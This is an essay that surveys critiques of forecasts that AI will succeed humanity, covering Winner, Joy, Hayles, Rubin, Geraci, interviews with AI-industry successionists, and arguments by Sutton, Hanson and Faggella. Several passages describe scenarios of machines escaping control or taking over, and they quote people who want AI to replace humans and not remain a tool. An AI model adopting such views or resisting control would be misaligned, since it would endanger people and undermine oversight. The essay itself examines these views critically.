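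He forecast the price of computing well but robots poorly, even a few years ahead. In a 2008 article he still thought that the first broadly competent universal robots might appear by 2010, though he counted only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots in the world and described their makers as struggling or defunct. The dates that matter most for succession, 2040 and after, depend on his weaker skill, forecasting robots, although so far he has always expected them too soon.

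The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years after the poll, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. The panel may still be right, but forecasters have been predicting that human-level AI was about that far away since long before anyone had a good reason to, so the agreement between these two groups adds little to whatever evidence they had.

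## Critical readings of the forecasts as elitist and unaccountable

Most of the critics who found the forecasts elitist examined how Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote rather than disputing their dates, and treated the wording as evidence of what these men took for granted. This is close reading, a method from literary study. The reader asks whom an author is addressing, who would gain from the events described, who makes the decisions, and what the author presents as beyond anyone's choice. Even the word "we" can matter, because a forecaster who writes that "we" will become machines must have some group of people in mind.

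Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, defended this kind of criticism in the preface to his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), which Axbom's *Why spend time criticising technology?* (2023) quotes. Winner remarked that if he were writing about literature, everyone would understand that his purpose was positive. A literary critic analyses a work and judges its qualities so that other readers can appreciate it better, and Winner wanted to do the same for technology.

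### Who was supposed to benefit

Winner (2002) began *Are Humans Obsolete?* with the claim that mainstream authors from the seventeenth century to the end of the twentieth assumed that the growth of knowledge would benefit humanity as a whole and "not only powerful elites". He quoted the philosopher René Descartes, who believed that keeping his discoveries in physics to himself would be a sin against the general good of mankind.

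Non-subscribers to *The Hedgehog Review*, which published the essay, can read only this opening, which ends before Winner discusses any forecaster. The title suggests he goes on to argue that if machines replace people, humanity can no longer be the lasting beneficiary of science, and someone has to explain who will benefit instead.

Winner returned to the subject in the chapter *Resistance Is Futile* (2004), subtitled "The Posthuman Condition and Its Advocates". Its argument, too, is publicly known only in outline. Muhlnickel, in *Is Human Nature Obsolete?*, a review of the volume that contains it, groups the chapter with essays that trace an idea through a long period of history. He also reports that Winner and two other contributors thought commercial forces contributed to the demand for genetic engineering. In their view, companies exploit people's wish for children and family life to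 sell them control over their children's bodies. This criticism concerns biology more than robots, but it also challenges the claim that the public will choose its own future by what it buys, because sellers influence those choices.

### How a machine can settle a political question

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980, reprinted in Winner's 1986 book) shows the method behind these essays more clearly. Winner defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. He argued that a technical design can establish such arrangements as firmly as a law can, usually with much less debate.

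Winner's best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Drawing on a biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them, Winner wrote that Moses kept them low to stop twelve-foot buses from passing. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would have had trouble reaching Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the parkways' rules excluded buses anyway.

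Winner's argument does not depend on anyone intending harm, however, and his example of the mechanical tomato harvester involves no such intent. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The researchers had solved a technical problem in a way that suited one group of farmers and ruined others. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending tax money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting the charge would mean giving up all research with any practical use.

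Winner argued that a community faces two decisions about a technology, whether to have it at all and how to design and arrange it. People have by far the most freedom when a technology is new, because investment and habit soon make early choices hard to reverse. He therefore thought new technologies deserved the same scrutiny as new laws.

Some technologies leave little room for redesign. Any country with an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever its form of government. But Winner wanted people to distinguish technologies that require a particular kind of authority from those that merely go well with it. He observed that in societies built on large technical systems, anyone who appeals to liberty or equality is likely to hear "that's no way to run a railroad", and practical necessity then overrides every other kind of reason. A reader can apply this to the forecasts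 by looking for where the author stops describing choices and starts describing necessities.

### Testing the two charges on Vinge and Moravec

Critics often call the forecasts both elitist, meaning that a few people speak for the whole species and would reap the gains, and unaccountable, meaning that the people affected have no way to refuse. Either can occur without the other. A handful of doctors might design a vaccination programme that helps everyone and that voters can cancel. If a billion customers each bought a slightly more capable machine every year, people might lose control of the economy without any elite having planned it or anyone having had the chance to vote against it.

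Vinge's 1993 essay describes a shrinking elite without recommending it, though one sentence can seem elitist when read alone. As automation takes over more demanding jobs, Vinge wrote, truly productive work becomes "the domain of a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He lists this among the symptoms by which people might recognise that the singularity was approaching, and goes straight on to mass unemployment. He also expected superhuman machines to surpass this elite soon afterwards.

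The charge of unaccountability fits Vinge better. After arguing that competition would defeat any law against superhuman machines, he added that people were still "the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, just as a small nudge determines how an avalanche starts. He did not go on to say who should set those conditions. He listed eleven lines of research, ranging from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to experiments on animal embryos. All were work for scientists and engineers, which suited his audience at a NASA-sponsored symposium, but none would give anyone else a say.

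In the best outcome Vinge described, people would become their own successors, and those who chose to remain unaltered could expect kind treatment, which might include "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The unaltered would wrongly believe that they were in charge, and Vinge counted this among humanity's most extravagant hopes. He did notice the problem of power when he proposed software to help teams work together, warning that in a political meeting it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

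Moravec gave the public a much larger role, since his plan relied on voters to tax the robot companies and share out the proceeds. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes Moravec's explanation from *Robot* of why this was necessary. In a completely free market, he argued, robots would push people out of existence by making food and land unaffordable, as northern mammals had displaced the marsupials of South America. Government "coercion", mainly taxation, could prevent this and support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

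Moravec's voting arrangement answers the charge of elitism fairly well, at least while it lasts, but it answers the charge of unaccountability less well. His voters make only the second of Winner's two decisions, how to arrange a world with superior robots. The robots already exist when voting begins, so the voters never decide whether to build them.

In the summary of *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that, "depending on your point of view", humanity would have produced a worthy successor or shaken off some of its inherited limitations. Both views are favourable, and the sentence omits the possibility that humanity had simply lost its place. This is only one sentence in a summary, and he described many dangers elsewhere, but he seems to have thought the outcome good on either view.

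### Winner's testimony to Congress

On 9 April 2003 Winner testified to the US House Committee on Science. The hearing, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, concerned a bill to fund research on building things at the scale of atoms. Minsky had supposed that nanotechnology would build artificial brains, so who should control it also mattered for succession.

Another witness was Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started to help society prepare for such technologies. In her testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), she told the committee that a "vast international economic and military momentum" was pushing humanity towards the goal of nanotechnology. She attributed this push to momentum rather than to people's choices, even though the legislators she was addressing were about to decide whether to fund the research and could have voted against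 it.

Winner (2003) recalled on his weblog that he was the only witness to question whether nanotechnology deserved support ahead of other national needs. His main proposal was for panels of ordinary citizens to assess the technology. He warned that ignoring public concerns about research had led to distrust and resistance, according to the House Science Committee's summary. He also testified that strong social forces drive the promoters of a new technology, while people with doubts "speak later and more hesitantly", according to the Lifeboat Foundation.

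In May the House put a version of his proposal into the bill, as Winner reported in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003). The Senate then cut the panels, after critics claimed that earlier attempts at citizen participation had not worked. The final law restored some of the wording, according to another of his posts on Technopolis (2004). Congress was therefore able to give the public a formal, though small, part in judging a technology that Peterson had described as driven by momentum. Citizens' panels can question research, which is one element of political accountability, but they cannot stop it or remove the people in charge.

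### Joy on giving up dangerous research

Bill Joy had gone further three years earlier and proposed that humanity should not pursue some kinds of knowledge at all. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of what Moravec and Kurzweil forecast about hardware. He thought that by 2030 engineers could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

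His alarm dated from 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and received part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. A long quotation in it described two ways intelligent machines might take over all work. In one, people let the machines make more and more decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the other, people keep control, but only "a tiny elite" controls the large systems. Since the elite no longer needs anyone's labour, everybody else depends on its goodwill.

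Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. The passage does show a weakness in the hope that AI will remain a tool. If a few people own machines that obey them perfectly, most others could lose their influence even if machines never succeed humanity.

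Joy most feared self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, engineered organism or microscopic machine that copies itself can spread out of control. Building one might take only knowledge, so a small group could do damage that had previously required a state. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and that international conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

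These precedents are evidence against the claim that nobody can ever refuse a technology. They offer less reassurance about enforcement, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that robotics would be harder to police than weapons, since companies were developing it for ordinary commercial reasons. Inspectors would need access to private laboratories and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so put their careers at risk.

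Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Such guidelines can affect how people build a machine, but not whether anyone builds it if its arrival is inevitable.

Joy did not say who would choose which research to give up. "If we could agree, as a species, what we wanted," he wrote, the future would be much less dangerous, but he described no procedure for reaching agreement. He hoped for a discussion among people from many backgrounds, but so far he had raised the matter at Aspen Institute events and proposed it to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, neither of which is known for public participation. A ban on research would also affect everyone, including patients the research might have cured, and a few experts could impose it with no more consultation than the forecasters had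 offered.

### Hayles on minds without bodies

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles objected to an assumption that the forecasters seldom defended. Moravec thought that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could carry as well as a body can. Hayles asked how anyone had come to find this plausible.

Hayles began with the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person or machine and has to decide whether it is human. Since the judge sees only words, the definition of intelligence excludes the body before the test begins. Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener had helped by defining information as separate from the material that carries it, a definition useful to engineers because the same message can travel by wire or by radio. Hayles argued that it was then a small step to imagine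 information as a bodiless fluid, and then to imagine a person as information. She compared the Turing test to a magic trick, in which the audience accepts the important assumption early and then watches for something else.

This kind of history shows that the assumption was a choice and that other people might have chosen differently. It does not show that Moravec was wrong, since a belief with a strange history can still be true. But it leaves him with more to prove, because the fact that a message survives a change of carrier is no reason to think that a person would.

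Hayles recommended caution about close partnerships between people and machines, but she did not object to them or see cause for alarm. In *An interview/dialogue with Albert Borgmann and N. Katherine Hayles* she gave the example of the X-29, an experimental fighter plane too unstable for a human to fly alone. Three computers voted on each adjustment, and the plane followed the majority. Her nightmare, which *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice* quotes, was a culture of posthumans who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being". According to Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, Hayles thought this picture preserved the worst of an older ideal, the free and rational individual who only happens to have a body.

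Her discussion of Turing connects this to power. He had tried to treat the world as a formal puzzle, but a British court convicted him for homosexuality and ordered hormone treatment. His reasoning could not protect him from authorities who had power over his body. An uploaded mind would still depend on a computer, and whoever controlled the computer would have power over the mind.

### Rubin on who "we" are

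*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), by the political scientist Charles T. Rubin in The New Atlantis, is the most hostile reading of the forecasts. Rubin called Moravec, Kurzweil and those who agreed with them "extinctionists" because they argued for the end of biological humanity as well as predicting it. He conceded that both sides were speculating about whether the extinctionists could succeed. He was interested in why the forecasters found the prospect attractive and why they presented it as necessary.

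Rubin drew much of his evidence from Moravec's and Kurzweil's own words. Moravec resented having "very insistent drives" that took enormous effort to satisfy and never went away. He identified himself with the pattern in his head and body and dismissed everything else as "jelly". Rubin concluded that both men deeply resented the human body and had mistaken a personal grievance for the interest of the species.

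Rubin then examined the forecasters' use of "we". Kurzweil wrote that "we" would be software. Moravec wrote that "we" would be immortal but would have to die bit by bit, as new parts replaced old ones to keep up with competitors. Moravec expected each person to end up a completely changed being whose present memories lay in a dusty archive. Rubin doubted that anyone would remain for "we" to refer to. He also asked whether the forecasters had "a Chinese peasant or an African tribesman" in mind when they used the word. He judged that, at best, they foresaw a world that "people like themselves would like".

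Rubin has a point that their vision is narrow. Moravec and Kurzweil describe at length what a mind could do with more speed and memory, and say much less about what matters to people who have never wanted either. But Rubin did not ask peasants for their views, and someone who buries a child or goes blind may resent the limits of the body as much as a roboticist does.

Two of his arguments are also in tension. If uploading destroys the self, which he thought all too possible, the wealthy people who upload first will not be there to benefit, so the elite gains nothing. He could still object that a few people would be making an irreversible mistake on behalf of everyone, which is a serious charge, but one of recklessness more than privilege.

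Rubin considered the power of computers too useful to limit. He instead wanted people to recover a richer understanding of human life, so that the forecasts' promises would tempt them less. This approach relies on persuasion, and it would protect those who refuse only if nearly everyone else refused too.

### Who would own the machines

If uploading works, wealth becomes an issue again. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, and who will have the opportunity to "merge" with AI. The article is mainly about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that humans could either fade away after starting digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it. The article also reports that he has signed up to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

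*The Nation* is certain that the rich would keep the digital afterlife for themselves, citing the gated communities and bunkers they already own or live in. These show that the rich like to live apart from other people, but companies usually make more money by selling to everybody than to a few hundred people, and a firm that could upload minds might well offer the service to the public for a monthly fee.

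An uploaded person who rented a computer by the month would still be unsafe, because they would exist only as long as the owner kept it running, and the owner could slow their mind down, copy it or alter it. A tenant can move out if the landlord behaves badly, but an uploaded person would need the owner's cooperation and another machine to go to. Wide access would therefore answer the charge of elitism but not the charge of unaccountability.

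Whether uploaded people could own the machines they run on depends partly on the price. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, a graphics card costing under $1,000 is already fast enough at low precision, and an uploaded person might own the hardware once memory became much cheaper. At Bostrom's upper estimate, the hardware would cost nearer to $1 million, and most people would have to rent it. In Winner's terms, uploading would be highly compatible with central control as long as computers able to run a brain remained expensive, though unlike the atomic bomb it does not require such control.

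### A forecast is not a wish

Defenders of the forecasters can answer that predicting an event is different from wanting it. Vinge admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable thinking about the singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty, so this is a good defence of him, and Rubin's label would not suit him. The label suits Moravec much better, since he described the machines as worthy successors and as his readers' "mind children".

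Forecasters can influence what happens even when they are not trying to. If enough people believe that resistance is useless, they will not resist, and the forecast will come true partly because they believed it. This gives critics a reason to object to claims of inevitability even when the person making them is sincere and alarmed. The claims may still be correct, since competition may be too strong to resist. That depends on the payoffs to the competitors and on how effective inspections are.

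Bad motives do not make a forecast false. A landowner who predicts that a railway will cross his fields may hope to profit and still be right about the route. In *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier observed that technologists tended to be more vocal than natural scientists about an imminent transformation. This could mean that they were promoting their own field or that they understood it best. Motives matter most when there is little other evidence. Anyone can check Moravec's figures for the price of computers without knowing how he felt about his body, but no independent evidence supports his confidence that a copied mind would be the same person.

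Close reading also depends on which passages the reader selects. Vinge's phrase about an elite looks much less damning in its paragraph than it does alone, while his remark about the appearance of mastery seems worse on closer reading. Neither passage shows how many people shared his views or whether any laboratory acted on them. Nobody had elected the critics, who were mostly professors, to speak for humanity either, but they were not proposing to replace it.

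### Hughes's democratic alternative

James Hughes accepted the worry about elites but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He wanted democratic governments to make sure that enhancements were safe and available to everyone. Hughes taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and directed the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to surpass human limits. He set out his position in *Citizen Cyborg*, which Rubin reviewed unfavourably in The New Atlantis. One of his proposals was a voucher that people could spend on health care or enhancement. Officials would ration these services by calculating how many years of life each one added, adjusted for the quality of those years.

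This directly answers the charge of elitism, and is a stronger reply than leaving access to the market. The software developer Ramez Naam, whose book Rubin also reviewed, expected prices to fall over time, as they had for laser eye surgery. Rubin pointed out that nobody would accept being told to wait for a lower price if the treatment prolonged life.

He objected to Hughes for a different reason. He argued that safety and fair distribution were not the only issues, since a wise society might decide not to develop some powers at all. This is again Winner's distinction between whether to have a technology and how to arrange it. But a democratic government that can regulate enhancement can also forbid it, so Hughes's citizens would have a way to refuse it that Vinge's do not.

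Hughes also proposed that citizenship should depend on being a person rather than on being human, so that democracies could include more kinds of beings. If intelligent machines qualified, this could undo the protection that democracy was supposed to give. A program that counted as a person could copy itself a million times before an election, and each copy would have as strong a claim to a vote as the original. Hughes would need a rule about copies, which any machines that already had the vote would help to write. Moravec avoided the problem by reserving the vote for humans.

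## Fieldwork and interviews with people who welcome succession

The forecasters' books show what a few authors hoped for in the 1990s. To find out whether the people who build intelligent machines share those hopes, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interviewed people at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec built his robots. In 2025 and 2026, several journalists did the same in and around the AI companies. They all interviewed whoever would talk to them rather than a random sample, often on condition of anonymity.

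### Religious hopes in robotics

Geraci began with popular science books on robotics and AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compared them with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, writings that foretell the end of the present world and the arrival of a better one. In these writings, believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly one to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three features in the robotics and AI books, which presented them as science.

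Moravec's scenario matches this pattern closely. He resented the demands of his body, expected minds to spread through space and saw uploading as a way to join them. Vinge's scenario matches it less well, because he dreaded much of what he forecast. Even Moravec's differs from the pattern in some ways, since it discusses corporate tax at length and has no last judgement to separate the righteous from the wicked.

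For his book, Geraci (2010) interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. He has been a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, according to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, so he could talk to people who built robots for a living at the university of Moravec, the best-known forecaster. But it was only one institute, and its staff may have been more familiar with Moravec's ideas, or more tired of them, than roboticists elsewhere. The users of Second Life had chosen to spend their free time in a world without physical bodies, so they were probably more open to uploading than most people.

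Geraci also argued that these hopes had influenced the National Science Foundation, which funds research for the US government, and had helped to make robotics and AI a priority. In an article for the journal *Zygon*, Geraci also cited Singularity University, a training institute associated with Kurzweil that had attracted money and publicity. These examples show that funders and journalists knew the ideas, but they are weaker evidence that hopes of immortality directed the money. An agency might support robotics for industrial or military reasons, and its officials might use the grander language to make the budget sound exciting.

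The historian David Noble had made a much broader argument in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced the link between invention and salvation back to the Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Noble followed this idea forward to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. He thought it did harm, because engineers who hope to transcend the human condition pay too little attention to what ordinary people need. His criticism resembles Winner's charge of elitism, although Noble blamed religious longing more than class interest.

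Noble worked from documents, and the long period his history covers is a difficulty as well as a strength. Nearly every European was a Christian for most of that period, so a historian can find religious language in the papers of people in other occupations as well as those of inventors. To show that religion drove technology, Noble would need to show that inventors with religious hopes did something that other inventors did not.

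Neither man's thesis refutes the forecasts. Johannes Kepler was searching for God's design in the motions of the planets, and his laws describe their orbits very well. A forecast's resemblance to religion is still a reason for care, because people check a claim less thoroughly when they want it to be true. Earlier prophets who expected the world to change completely within their lifetimes were also wrong. How much that record counts against Moravec depends on whether his forecast is more like those prophecies or like other extrapolations from the price of computers, which have been more accurate.

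Geraci has given separate reasons for doubting the forecasts. In *Engineering prophecies* he wrote that a machine able to answer someone's email might only show how little people had come to expect from correspondence. He thought the step from such conveniences to godlike machines was far larger than its advocates admitted. This objection rests on evidence, and the mathematical proofs of November 2026 have weakened it. The proofs do not affect whether the people who want godlike machines got the idea from the Book of Revelation.

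### Journalists among the AI builders

For a 2025 essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, David Price interviewed people who welcome succession. He wrote about well-known people, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on machines that learn from rewards, and Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. Named interviewees can be held to what they say, but people willing to speak on the record often have secure jobs or businesses that benefit from attention.

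The essay also mentions Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Price drew on a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled an argument at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 in which Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Because this is a recollection of a conversation, it is better evidence of Page's general attitude than of his exact position.

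Sigal Samuel went to a symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. She wrote in Vox that, to attend, she had to promise to name only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that influence American policy on AI. The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly.

Afterwards Samuel joined a couple of dozen guests for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist told her that AI should work out how to merge with people and then take charge of its own evolution and theirs, though only a select group of humans would make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company said he did not mind if nobody survived, because the machines had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But few people would accept a library as a substitute for its readers,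 even though it also preserves human writing.

Samuel concluded that this was not a fringe view. Her evidence shows that some people in influential jobs hold it, but an invitation-only event on the merits of replacing humanity will attract people who like the idea. Some of those present, including Samuel and the former congressman Brad Carson, were firmly against it. Faggella told Carson that he was in probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, and if he was right, the view is rare elsewhere.

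Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives in San Francisco, has had longer and more regular access. She told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about AI, that she talks to researchers from the leading laboratories for an hour each and asks how they expect AI to change the world. They include friends, acquaintances and strangers, and everything is off the record. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all had no idea. Most expected AI to displace many workers within a few years.

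Sun then asked why they were building it. The most common answer was that AI would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from dull work. Many also believed that somebody would build superhuman AI anyway, so they might as well try to make it safer and earn some money. These people hope humanity will benefit, and they are not successionists.

A smaller group held views that Sun calls "successionist-lite". At a conference workshop, a man complained that everyone was worrying about the fate of humans, while he was more concerned that "the monkeys", meaning people, might still be running things. Another influential man told her on a walk that he cared more about what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Sun said that such views were neither common nor the majority position in the laboratories. Her examples came from casual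 conversations, and readers cannot check who the men were or whether they would say the same in public.

*Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, in The MIT Press Reader, concedes that many people who imagine godlike machines may not be entirely serious. Sun's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, similarly suggested that these were young men striking a pose. Sun agreed that there was a lot of exaggeration but thought jokes can reveal beliefs people hesitate to state directly. She gave the example of the "permanent underclass", a half-serious phrase for everyone who will own no share of an AI company when human labour loses its value. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley had told her that about half the students in her year were graduating early to work at AI laboratories.

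That is second-hand, and the students may have just wanted the high salaries. But it is the right kind of evidence, because people seldom change their career plans for an idea they are only joking about. The equivalent for successionism would be a researcher who refused to work on controlling AI because he did not want anyone to control it.

Even a rare belief could matter if the right person held it. Sun pointed out that very few people can build frontier AI, and that individual convictions have decided important questions before. DeepMind was running out of money in its early days until one investor, Luke Nosek, backed it because he believed general AI was possible. But the researchers she interviewed thought competition between companies would decide the outcome whatever any of them believed. Both can be true at different times, since DeepMind had few competitors when Nosek invested, whereas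 a company that stopped in 2026 would leave several others competing.

Sun also spent weeks interviewing people in China. Qureshi summarises her conclusion as "techno-determinist pragmatism", meaning that people there used AI because they thought it was coming anyway, not because they were especially hopeful about it. Geraci had argued in *Zygon* that different religious environments encourage different attitudes to robots, and the contrast with California is roughly what he would expect. But China and California also differ in wealth, politics and the structure of their technology industries, so religion may explain little of the contrast.

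### Sutton on AIs as children

Sutton compares AIs to children and sees nothing sacred about human DNA. Parents do not expect to control their children for ever, and most are glad if their children surpass them. In his view people should feel the same pride in machines that go beyond them. He gave his reasons for thinking succession inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

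1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will acquire resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AIs or people enhanced by AI would succeed present-day humans. The last step of his argument, that greater intelligence brings power, is Kevin Warwick's argument from human dominance over animals. It has the same weakness, since intelligence alone does not give anyone power. The first step, that people do not agree on how to run the world, is true but proves less than Sutton needs. Governments have limited nuclear tests and banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer without first reaching such an agreement. And if succession were inevitable, people would have a reason to prepare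 for it, but its inevitability would not be a reason to be pleased about it.

The comparison with children also omits much of what makes being outlived acceptable. Children normally take over when their parents are old or dead, and they do not usually take their parents' home and livelihood while the parents still need them. Parents are also answerable to their neighbours, and nobody would praise a couple for refusing to restrain a child they knew might kill everyone in the street.

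Yoshua Bengio, who also holds a Turing Award and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has warned of this sort of risk, though he was discussing advanced AI in general and not replying to Sutton. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that it was "not acceptable" to deploy models that might be used against people or escape human control. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him comparing the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity".

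Bengio's warning gives even a convinced successionist a reason to wait. Someone who wants humanity to have an admirable heir should not want a company to release a machine that nobody can control before the company can tell whether it is admirable or monstrous. If it turned out to be monstrous, nobody would have the power to try again.

Sutton may well be right about DNA. If doctors could replace every gene in a woman's body without changing her memories or character, her friends would still want her to live, because they care about her rather than her DNA. For the same reason, they would object to replacing her with a cleverer stranger, whatever the stranger was made of.

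### Hanson on AIs as descendants

Robin Hanson, the economist who had commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, made a related evolutionary argument in July 2026. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argued that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals living at the same time, even those who resemble them, and reliably indulge their descendants, even those who are different. Hanson classes future AIs as descendants and thinks people should treat them that way.

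He insists that he means the word literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, as he states it, a thing's descendants are the similar later things that it causes to exist and that tend to do the same in turn. DNA is one way of passing on features, and culture is another. A novelist whose book leads other authors to write similar novels has descendants in this sense, and so does someone who releases a computer virus, although the virus will probably soon die out. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that:

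- inherit more of one's features;
- most need one's support;
- do least harm to one's other descendants;
- are likely to spread widely in many different circumstances.

He believes that advanced AIs will do well by this standard, because they are already absorbing human culture.

One of Hanson's readers objected that he had not said why anyone should care about such descendants. Evolution and tradition have made people care about their children, and calling a machine by the same name does not transfer the feeling. The objection is strong because Hanson's two habits describe what evolved creatures tend to do. The fact that a tendency evolved, as jealousy did, is not a sufficient reason to act on it.

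Another difficulty is that AIs that took land, energy and work from human children would be harming Hanson's other descendants, so he should rank them low on that criterion from his own list. They would also be alive at the same time as the people they displaced. Hanson says that future AIs are descendants and not rivals "today", but once built they could be both, and he has just explained that evolved creatures are wary of rivals. His argument therefore supports indulging AIs that leave room for people, but not welcoming every form of succession.

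### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella wants AI to replace humanity only if it deserves to, a condition that Sutton and Hanson do not emphasise. At another of his symposia, in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, he defined a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life. According to a press account reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he said he was not interested in an AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

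In New York, he argued that consciousness, the capacity for experience, may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe. He described it as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have far better experiences than any human, he said, then insisting on keeping humans in charge would mean valuing humanity above consciousness itself.

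Much depends on whether the machines would be conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AIs would have to be conscious before he accepted them as successors. He thought this far from certain, since consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves and present AIs have nothing like them. He would also want successors to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about things like art and philosophy. There is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and as with Moravec's uploaded patient, a machine's claim to be conscious would not settle the matter. Unconscious machines could therefore replace humanity while reporting that they were more conscious than humans had been.

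Samuel raised a different objection, that value is always value to someone. Humans matter to humans, and no cosmic judge exists to award the universe to the most valuable species. *Futurism* found successionists inconsistent because they treat humanity as a disposable stage in evolution while assuming that conscious beings have a special place in the universe. Faggella could answer that he values consciousness in general, not its human form in particular. That would be consistent, but he would still have to explain why people who are already conscious should be replaced by beings who do not yet exist.

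His definition also doesn't specify who "you" are. If "you" means everyone, no AI would qualify as a worthy successor until nearly all of humanity agreed to give way to it, and almost nobody could complain. If it means only the people in the mansion, their decision would be a clear case of what Winner's successors call unaccountable power.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who started the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, asks for less than Faggella does. He wants people to have faith in the universe's tendency to produce ever more intelligent systems and to develop AI as fast as possible. According to Samuel, he has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a physical tendency may not lead to anything worth having. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession* observed that one should distrust a formula for value if it gives its highest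 score to a uniform cloud of gas. The same reader thought gentler versions of successionism were possible, in which people come to prefer a particular AI because it is kind and wise.

### TESCREAL and the dispute over labels

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it covers too few people. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that they described in a 2024 paper:

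| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should take people beyond their biological limits |
| Extropianism | A transhumanist movement of the 1990s that sought unlimited life and growth |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming, and people should work to bring it about safely |
| Cosmism | Minds should spread through space and remake it |
| Rationalism | An online community that studies clear thinking and the risks of AI |
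| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | What happens to the very distant future matters enormously |

Torres and Gebru traced these movements to the eugenics of the twentieth century, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They also criticised alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values. According to SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), they argued that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers would not protect everybody else. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Torres's view that those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it share the same futuristic faith and disagree only about the outcome.

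In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres argued that journalists had noticed only one kind of person who wants humanity replaced, the successionists, who would build separate machines and let them take over. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but hope to become posthuman themselves, by altering their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres expects much the same result for everyone who stays human. Posthumans would run the world and have no reason to spend resources on a useless species, so humans would soon die out.

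The biologist on Samuel's balcony wanted people to merge with AI, so a narrow definition of successionism would exclude him. But he expected most of humanity to be left behind, and those people would be no better off than if the new rulers had never been human.

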